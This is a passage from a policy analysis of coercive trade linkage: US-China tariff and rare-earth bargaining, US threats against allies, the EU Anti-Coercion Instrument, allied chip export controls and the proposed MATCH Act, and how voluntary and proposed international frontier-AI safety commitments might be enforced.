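Australia mostly absorbed the pressure, while a larger target can also put pressure on the threatener. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis as a bargain between two governments under political pressure at home. If L₁ is the pressure on the target's government and L₂ the pressure on the threatener's, the target's concession is worth

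x = ½(L₁ − L₂)

Suppose a cut-off puts pressure of 8 on the target and 2 on the threatener, and the target makes a concession worth 3. If the target retaliates, raising the pressure on the threatener to 6, its concession falls to 1. If the target has also built up stockpiles that reduce the pressure on itself to 4, the threatener has to make a concession worth 1 instead.

In this model, reducing the pressure on the target by one unit helps it as much as adding one unit to the pressure on the threatener. But a government can retaliate within days, while finding or building an alternative usually takes years. The model also includes a social norm among the target's public against giving in, which lets the government bear some shortages before it comes under any pressure.

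### The United States and China

China retaliated against US tariffs in 2025. In February, President Trump put a 10% tariff on most Chinese goods, citing illegal drugs. By mid-April, his new tariffs on China added up to 145%, and China had responded with 125%. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, so carmakers elsewhere soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week in May. That month, the United States cut its new tariffs to 30% and China cut its to 10%.

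Technology limits then became part of the bargain. In July, the United States let the chip company Nvidia resume sales to China of an AI chip it had blocked in April, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to magnet supplies. In September, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In October, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on industrial diamonds and battery technology, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

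At a summit in South Korea on October 30, 2025, the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and halved its drug-related tariff. China paused its October controls for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. Washington had presented the ownership rule as a security measure, but suspended it to get minerals. Any agreement that relies on restricting chips faces the same risk, because a target with leverage of its own can make the restrictions negotiable.

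The truce has survived through short extensions. China's pause on the October controls now runs until January 10, 2027, and in late November China extended its suspension of a separate set of mineral controls into 2027, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that the return of Chinese controls could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

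Neither side has fully delivered what the other wants. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China is on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the escalation. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese official, said China had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once. A new American rule further restricting China's access to AI chips took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

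Both countries are also using the truce to hedge. In July 2025, the US Defense Department bought a stake in the rare-earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, and the company plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. China is building up its own chip industry. Each government can expect its leverage to shrink within a few years, which probably tempts it to use that leverage soon, although doing so makes the other side hedge faster.

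### American threats against allies and partners

Trump also threatened many countries that are friendlier to the United States. Some threats concerned trade practices, and others were clear cases of coercive issue linkage.

| Target | Demand | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, January 2025 | Accept deportation flights | 25% tariff, rising to 50% | Agreed within a day |
| Canada, June 2025 | Drop a tax on digital services | End of trade talks and new tariffs | Dropped the tax |
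| European Union, July 2025 | Trade concessions | 30% tariff | Accepted a 15% tariff and promised to cut its own |
| Brazil, July 2025 | End the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro | 50% tariff | Refused, and a court convicted him |
| Denmark and seven other European countries, January 2026 | Let the United States buy Greenland | 10% tariff, rising to 25% | Refused, and Trump withdrew the threat |

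The targets gave in on flights, taxes and tariffs, and refused when the demand concerned their courts or territory. This matches the older sanctions data, in which modest demands succeeded more often. But this is a small selection of cases, and they differ in other ways. Brazil, for example, sells much more to China than to the United States, and American consumers disliked paying more for coffee. The United States exempted Brazilian coffee and beef in November 2025.

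Canada tried both retaliation and hedging. In March 2025, it put 25% tariffs on C$30 billion of American goods, but it removed many of them that September without a deal. Prime Minister Mark Carney set a goal of doubling exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. In January 2026, Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff in exchange for lower Chinese tariffs on canola, and Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff on Canadian goods. The share of Canada's goods exports going to the United States fell from about 76% in 2024 to about 67% in October 2025, partly because of unusually large gold shipments to other countries.

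The EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them when it accepted the 15% deal. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the deal partly by citing security and Ukraine, so the EU's dependence on American military support seems to have weakened its position on trade. EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reports that the EU formally adopted the promised tariff changes in June 2026.

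The United States kept up the pressure after the concession. That same month, it opened an investigation into the prices Germany pays for medicines, and by August it was accusing the EU of helping China evade tariffs, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Repeated demands give a target more reason to hedge. In January 2026, the EU signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded negotiations on another with India. Both sets of talks had begun about two or more decades earlier, and American tariffs probably helped finish them.

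### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a law for responding to this kind of pressure. It proposed the law in December 2021, while China was blocking trade with Lithuania over the opening of a Taiwanese office there, and the law took effect two years later. According to the European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries* (2023), the law applies when a country outside the EU uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to push the EU or a member state into a particular choice. This is close to the definition of coercive linkage.

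The procedure has four steps:

1. The European Commission examines the case, normally for no more than four months.
2. The Council, which represents the member governments, decides whether coercion is taking place. This takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population, and it should take eight to ten weeks.
3. The EU tries to end the coercion through talks or mediation.
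4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, including tariffs and limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property rights.

The whole process could take about a year. Trump's threat over Greenland lasted four days.

The EU had never used the instrument when that threat came, and French president Emmanuel Macron called for its use. In November 2026, *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) still described the main obstacle as getting member states to agree to deploy it. The threat of using it may have helped over Greenland, but share prices had also fallen sharply and NATO's secretary general had offered Trump talks on Arctic security.

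*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, helps explain why agreement is so difficult. It counts 27 public episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. Even the broadest episode directly affected only seven countries, and 12 of the EU's 27 members do not appear in the data. To reach 15 votes, governments that a threat has not affected have to risk retaliation for the sake of those it has. This is another free-rider problem, in which the public good is the EU's reputation for resisting threats.

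GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and that governments keep control over countermeasures. The Commission plans a fund-like "solidarity mechanism" for members that face coercion or retaliation. Sharing the losses could matter more than a faster procedure because it would reduce the threat's effect on the targeted country.

### What the courts changed

Trump based many of his tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which let him impose them almost overnight and at any rate he chose. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. The ruling affected more than $130 billion in tariffs already collected, and the administration imposed replacements under another law within hours, according to Leadership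 Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

That other law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows tariffs of at most 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends them. Higher tariffs usually require an investigation first, which gives the targeted country months to prepare. The ruling did not affect the tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, because they rest on a different law.

A threatened country weighs the possible loss by the chance that the threat will be carried out. Suppose it would lose 4 by giving in and 6 from a tariff. It should give in only if it thinks the chance of the tariff is above two thirds. The ruling made large tariffs slower and legally riskier to impose, so it presumably lowered some countries' estimates below that threshold.

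But the effect on the EU was small, and it approved its side of the 2025 deal four months after the ruling. Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) reported that in July, as the replacement tariffs were about to expire, the EU was preparing to accept new ones. Cars are among the EU's most important exports, and the threat to them was still legally sound. Trump also kept making large threats. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported that he threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes.

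In principle, a court that limits a president's threats could serve the same purpose as the self-imposed limit in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model. But a limit reassures other countries only if they expect it to hold, and they saw the administration look for a way around this one the same day.

### How long does leverage last?

No study gives a general figure, but a few cases show how quickly targets, or countries that feared becoming targets, reduced their dependence.

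| Case | Change in dependence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Australian goods that China restricted | Other buyers replaced about 80% of lost sales | About 1 year |
| EU imports of Russian gas | From about 45% of gas imports to about 15% | 2 years (2021–23) |
| Chinese imports of American soybeans | From about 40% of soybean imports to about 20% | 8 years (2016–24) |
| Japanese imports of Chinese rare earths | From about 90% of rare-earth imports to about 60% | About 10 years |

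Leverage over a commodity with many other buyers or sellers may last only a year or two, but leverage over a specialised input that few countries can process seems to last closer to a decade. Leverage probably lasts longer on average than these cases suggest, since people tend to study the countries that managed to diversify.

Moving quickly was also expensive. European gas prices briefly reached more than ten times their usual level in August 2022, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and companies. Japan began reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths after China held back shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010. It financed an Australian mining company, built up stockpiles and found ways to use less. But it still relied on China for nearly all of its heavy rare earths, the scarcer kind that magnets need to work at high temperatures. In January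 2026, China restricted exports to Japan again, this time in a dispute over Taiwan.

Dependence can also return once the pressure stops. In the year after China lifted its wine tariffs, Australian producers sold it about A$1 billion of wine, close to what they had sold before the dispute. Each producer chose the best-paying market and had little reason to consider the leverage this gave China over Australia. Diversification therefore tends to last only if a government keeps paying for it, or if companies have already built factories and mines that are worth running after the threat ends.

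## Are threats holding together the coalition that controls AI chips?

Leverage lasts over specialised inputs such as advanced chips, and since about 2019 the United States has used it to get its allies to keep chips and chipmaking machines away from China. Its threats have worked well on companies, but governments have given way more slowly, mostly to quiet pressure for limited steps. By early December 2026, the open ultimatum in the MATCH Act had led to European protests but no new controls.

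### Why chips give leverage

Companies in several countries take part in making AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chip factories buy most of their machines from five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands.

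The hardest step to replace in chipmaking is lithography, which uses light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines can also make advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

China needs only one willing supplier of each machine, so controls on a machine work only if every supplier refuses to sell it. For immersion lithography, the suppliers are in the Netherlands and Japan, where Nikon makes machines similar to the Dutch ones. For machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it, even a complete coalition may not be enough. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese companies already make these machines at or near the level that advanced chips require.

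### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If a factory in Taiwan uses American software or machines to make a chip for a Chinese customer, the US government can require an American licence for the sale, even though the chip never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such software or machines. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts, usually when controlled parts make up more than 25% of the value.

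The Commerce Department showed how strong this threat could be in 2020, when it used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC complied quickly and stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand. Huawei needed about three years to find a poorer substitute, an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with foreign DUV machines, which Huawei released in a phone in August 2023.

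The rule puts pressure on companies, most of which have good reason to give in. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China would cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. If ASML refused to comply, it could lose the American parts it needs for machines it sells everywhere, including light sources from Cymer, its California subsidiary. In the terms of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, complying would cost ASML about a seventh of its revenue, while losing access to those parts would threaten nearly all of it.

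Carrying out the largest version of this threat would hurt the United States, because American chipmakers and TSMC's factories in Arizona need ASML's machines. But it could impose smaller penalties, such as restricting American components only in machines bound for China or fining a company for a particular shipment. Truman had no smaller penalties available under the Battle Act in 1952.

### How the Dutch and Japanese governments joined

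The first Dutch concession came before any public threat. ASML had a licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and American officials lobbied the Dutch government to stop the sale. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited in 2019, they showed him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch let the licence lapse. ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China, which makes this the coalition's best example of lasting compliance.

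In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and tools to China without waiting for its allies. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. Washington then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own companies, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding whose terms they have never published.

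Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, effective that July. Dutch controls on the more advanced immersion lithography machines followed in September. Both governments avoided naming China and presented the controls as their own security policy. It is hard to tell how much each was responding to American pressure rather than its own concerns, since either motive would have produced the same rules.

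A later dispute is better evidence about the threat. In October 2023, the United States began requiring its own licenses for two older models of ASML immersion machine bound for advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring Dutch licenses for those machines, and ASML no longer had to apply to Washington. The Netherlands recovered its authority by adopting a control close to the American one. The MATCH Act would repeat this sequence on a larger scale.

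The demand that allies stop servicing machines already in China met more resistance. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had warned allies that the United States might use the foreign direct product rule if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced technology. Chinese officials threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it restricted sales and servicing further, and Toyota worried about losing minerals it needed for cars. American officials discussed with Japan how to secure other supplies of these minerals, a form of reward linkage.

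In December 2024, the United States extended the rule to more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption rewarded these countries for their existing controls, but it also weakened the threat over servicing, because they were exempted without stopping their companies' work in China. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while American companies cannot.

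I would call this partial compliance because both governments accepted the controls on new machines but kept a profitable exception. There is little evidence that either was hedging by trying to end its toolmakers' reliance on American parts.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced on April 2, gives allies 150 days, the figure most news reports mention. Later that month, the bill's sponsor offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gives allies more time and softens the rules.

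| | As introduced | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply advanced Chinese factories | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Servicing, if an ally misses the deadline | Require a US licence and refuse it | Require a US licence |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years |

Both versions of the bill combine countrywide and facility controls. Countrywide controls cover important machines and components sent almost anywhere in China. Facility controls cover nearly everything containing American technology if the buyer is an advanced Chinese factory. The bill would lower the 25% threshold for controlled American parts to zero, so even a tiny amount of American content would trigger the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the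 April version would restrict five Chinese chip companies by name.

The replacement text applies countrywide controls only to equipment that China cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This limit on the demand is sensible because blocking a machine that Chinese companies already make well would cost allies sales for little benefit. The text also exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese firms.

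Servicing includes installation, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice as well as repairs. IO+ reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and that the factories' yields, the share of chips that work, would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the tools could become inoperable within a year, but it doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the tools in China are Chinese and could change employers. Spare parts would be harder to replace, and nobody knows how strictly Washington would enforce a ban on them.

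Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* says that lawmakers removed some restrictions from the bill after objections from allies and American technology companies, but kept a new countrywide limit on ASML's immersion machines. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* reports that the committee advanced the bill on April 22.

### A penalty that resembles the demand

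Washington's threat to restrict ASML's sales to China under American law is believable because carrying it out would give Washington much of what it wants. But that overlap also weakens the Dutch government's reason to comply, since ASML would lose roughly the same sales under Dutch law if the government adopted the controls itself.

Whether the Dutch adopt the controls affects who decides on licences and who takes the blame. If they adopted them, they would keep their own licensing system, and the United States could lift its restrictions on Dutch exports. But they would also have accepted that Washington could set the standard, and China would have more reason to retaliate against them. If they refused, they could tell Beijing that the decision was American.

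Refusal would be awkward for ASML, though. IO+ notes that the company could face legal risks under China's Blocking Rules, which are meant to counter foreign laws that reach into China. The United States would also find enforcement harder without Dutch officials' help. The bill could therefore get companies to comply without agreement between governments, but they would probably comply only as long as the United States enforced it.

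### The European objections

The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*. The government prefers to judge licences case by case. Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, collects later objections that Reuters and Bloomberg reported:

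- On November 25, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that his government was working to prevent the bill's passage. He and his Chinese counterpart also reaffirmed their consultations on export controls.
- On November 30, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He said the EU shared the goal of preventing misuse and denied that its controls leaked.
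- On December 2, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". Beside him in Paris, French president Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure.

French trade minister Nicolas Forissier said all EU instruments remained available, which would include the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but that France would not react impulsively.

The Global Times has an interest in showing a split between the United States and Europe, but the European statements are fairly clear. They object to American jurisdiction over European companies, and none rejects controls on China altogether. The Dutch are openly refusing a new demand while keeping an old promise, which this report does not count as defection. The Beijing declaration might be mild hedging, since it keeps a channel open to the country the controls target.

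The 1982 pipeline dispute suggests that the allies might refuse. ChinaTalk argues that the chip case is different because the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American jurisdiction over chip tools, and the bill threatens particular companies rather than the allies' national security. Both points have some force, but Dutch ministers now treat the right to set export policy as a national interest in itself, which makes a concession harder than the financial stakes alone would suggest.

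ASML still has substantial sales at risk, up to $9 billion according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen has also argued that limits would push Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the theory of hedging predicts the same thing.

### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include it and two other chip bills. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

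Support for limiting chip exports grew in November, after reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on the limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

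IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the equipment bill was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against it.

House Republicans published a text of the defence bill at about the same time. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a short report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes the bill's limits on chips but does not mention equipment. That omission is consistent with Gallego's warning but does not confirm that negotiators dropped the MATCH Act.

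Announcing a threat and then debating it at length also gives China, the final target, time to prepare, even if the allies eventually comply. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. If the bill became law on the last day of 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, almost 14 months after the bill's introduction. A 240-day deadline with the full extension would fall in late October.

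### Pax Silica and the letter to 35 countries

The United States has also tried to build a wider coalition. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a framework to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as non-binding. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the framework encourages them to coordinate export controls.

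In July 2026, Chinese president Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June, also joined the Chinese group. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), an August Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, found no other country in both.

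The State Department drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and conflicting initiatives, according to Reuters, which saw the draft. The 35 had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote, without naming China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether it would change the wording first. It is unclear whether the letter was ever sent, so no country's later behaviour can be counted as a response to it.

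The threat in the draft is weak because a country that chose China would lose little more than access to some investment projects. The United States wanted Kazakhstan to join partly for its minerals, and would lose that potential supply by expelling it. Kazakhstan borders China and trades heavily with it, so it has good reason to keep both memberships. Keeping both is hedging rather than defection, since the declaration is non-binding and Washington had not yet told members they must choose.

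In Barrett and Dannenberg's coordination game, outsiders get no special benefits elsewhere, but a rival organization could provide them. If China offers investment or free models to countries that the United States excludes, those countries lose less by staying out, and the coalition needs a larger penalty to have the same effect. Forcing every country to choose might therefore make both groups smaller.

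### What the controls have achieved

Sales figures show how much a government can comply with a narrow rule while trade in related goods grows. ASML's annual reports give these totals for China:

| Year | Sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €9.5 billion | 29% |

ASML's sales of chipmaking machines to China more than tripled in the two years after the United States began pressing for tighter controls. Most of the machines were not advanced enough to be restricted. Chinese companies also bought early because they expected stricter rules, and ASML could fill their delayed orders once other customers cut back. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% in 2026, but the stockpiled machines will keep working.

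American companies also sold chipmaking equipment to China. A US House committee found in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five leading toolmakers, three of which are American. That was 66% more than in 2022. The allies are therefore not simply free riding on American restraint, although American companies have a fair complaint about servicing.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. These figures cover different periods and cannot be added, but they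 suggest a large trade.

Most smuggling is a failure of enforcement, not a government's decision to defect. Malaysia, a common transit point, began requiring permits to export American AI chips in July 2025, after Washington asked it to watch shipments more closely. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to track advanced processors, which could reveal diversion even when a transit country had little interest in looking for it.

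China's output of AI chips has grown, but from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, an American export-control official, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026. China still has no commercial EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, but that it had not yet made working chips.

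Huawei also got help from inside the coalition. The think tank CSIS reported that Huawei had used shell companies to trick TSMC into making more than two million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Huawei's leading chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips, or five years of production at the rate Kessler estimated for 2025. If both estimates are roughly right, this deception mattered more than a year or two of restrictions on new tools. TSMC had complied with the rule as it understood it, which shows why a threat against a company depends on reliable information about its customers.

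The controls have probably slowed China, mainly by denying it EUV machines, though none of the evidence shows what China would have produced without the controls. It is less clear how much threats contributed. The refusal to sell China EUV machines rested on lobbying and shared intelligence, while the Huawei ban and the 2023 extension to older machines relied on American jurisdiction.

### Does inconsistent American policy weaken the threat?

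The United States has asked allies to give up sales while allowing its own companies to make some. In July 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Washington still allows H200 sales case by case. According to ChinaTalk, the administration has not substantially updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, though in November 2026 it restricted access through foreign data centres.

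IO+ reports that Dutch and German members of the European Parliament think selective enforcement could erode trust in American leadership on technology. Their complaint resembles the one over American grain sales during the pipeline dispute. The United States is also divided at home. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi in September.

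Inconsistent US policy could make the danger seem less serious and make allies doubt that the controls will last. Suppose joint controls would be worth 6 to an ally's security if every supplier kept them, and would cost it 4 in lost sales. If the ally thinks there is an even chance that Washington will trade the controls away, the expected benefit falls to 3, and the ally does better to stay out unless the threatened penalty is greater than 1.

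Selling China chips while restricting chipmaking tools is a coherent way to keep leverage, because selling chips may keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, while selling tools helps China become independent. But Congress justifies the MATCH Act by the military importance of AI, so an ally could reasonably ask why an American chip that trains a Chinese model is less dangerous than a Dutch machine that helps make a Chinese chip.

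Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, reports that the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix planned to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York with income from expanding its memory plant in Dalian, China. The Commerce Department was reluctant to let it install the American equipment it needed there. Washington wanted the New York investment but also wanted to limit the Dalian business that would help pay for it. By seeking permission, SK Hynix was complying, but its plan would have kept it invested in both countries.

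Writing the controls into law could make American policy more predictable. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests the president might have to bargain with Congress. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would stop a president from trading away equipment controls in talks with Beijing, though the administration could still choose how strictly to enforce them.

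The chip clauses in the defence bill would leave some of the inconsistency in place. RIA Novosti reports that they would require officials to refuse licences for the most advanced chips, but would let companies ship other controlled chips to China, up to half the volume they ship to American users. An ally that stopped servicing Chinese factories would give up income to slow China's production of chips that American companies could still sell there.

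## What commitments on frontier AI safety exist, and how would proposed treaties enforce them?

The chip controls limit what China can buy but do not limit the AI systems that companies inside the coalition build. Companies and governments have made international promises about those systems since 2023, but the main ones are voluntary, and a signatory that breaks one faces little more than criticism. AI treaties with economic penalties exist only as proposals.

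### Promises without penalties

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a plan for assessing severe risks and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, which it decides for itself. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

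The companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish these plans. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 12 published plans by that March. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing a model that spring before it published details of its safety tests. Google said it had honoured its commitments. The commitments include no procedure for settling such disputes and no penalty for a breach. Even full compliance would be weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies do, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published similar plans before making them.

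French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The first list, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), had six governments and ten companies, and the declaration remains open to others. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

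The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, make sure they can shut their models down, even during training and internal use, and support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so any enforcement would come from national law. A company whose government has no such standards has promised very little. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to a list of urgent needs that in the Canadian version covers only transparency,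 incident reporting and risk management, but the declaration gives governments no way to check on each other.

Two later initiatives seek to involve more countries. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported that London wanted to bring international AI norms to the G20. Burnham's office says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

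The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text, and the G20 cannot penalise a country that ignores its commitments.

### Market access under the EU AI Act

The European Union already makes access to its market depend on AI safety rules. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The company then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model.

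This threat is fairly credible, because keeping a dangerous model off the market also protects Europeans, much as turning away substandard tankers protected coastal states. But it puts pressure on companies, not governments, and it mostly concerns models sold in Europe. A developer that kept a dangerous system for its own use could largely avoid the rules, and the Act exempts military systems. A treaty would have to cover both internal and military use.

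### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, instead of companies, based on whether their regulators apply international standards to civilian AI. Other countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries, and the organisation could require countries to adopt both restrictions to be certified.

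That condition would address free riding among the enforcers, because a country that kept trading with the target could lose its own certification.

GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that the design follows existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. In January 2014, for example, American regulators found that India's aviation authority fell short of international standards and barred Indian airlines from adding routes to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The penalty worked in this case, where the airlines wanted the routes and the remedy was cheap.

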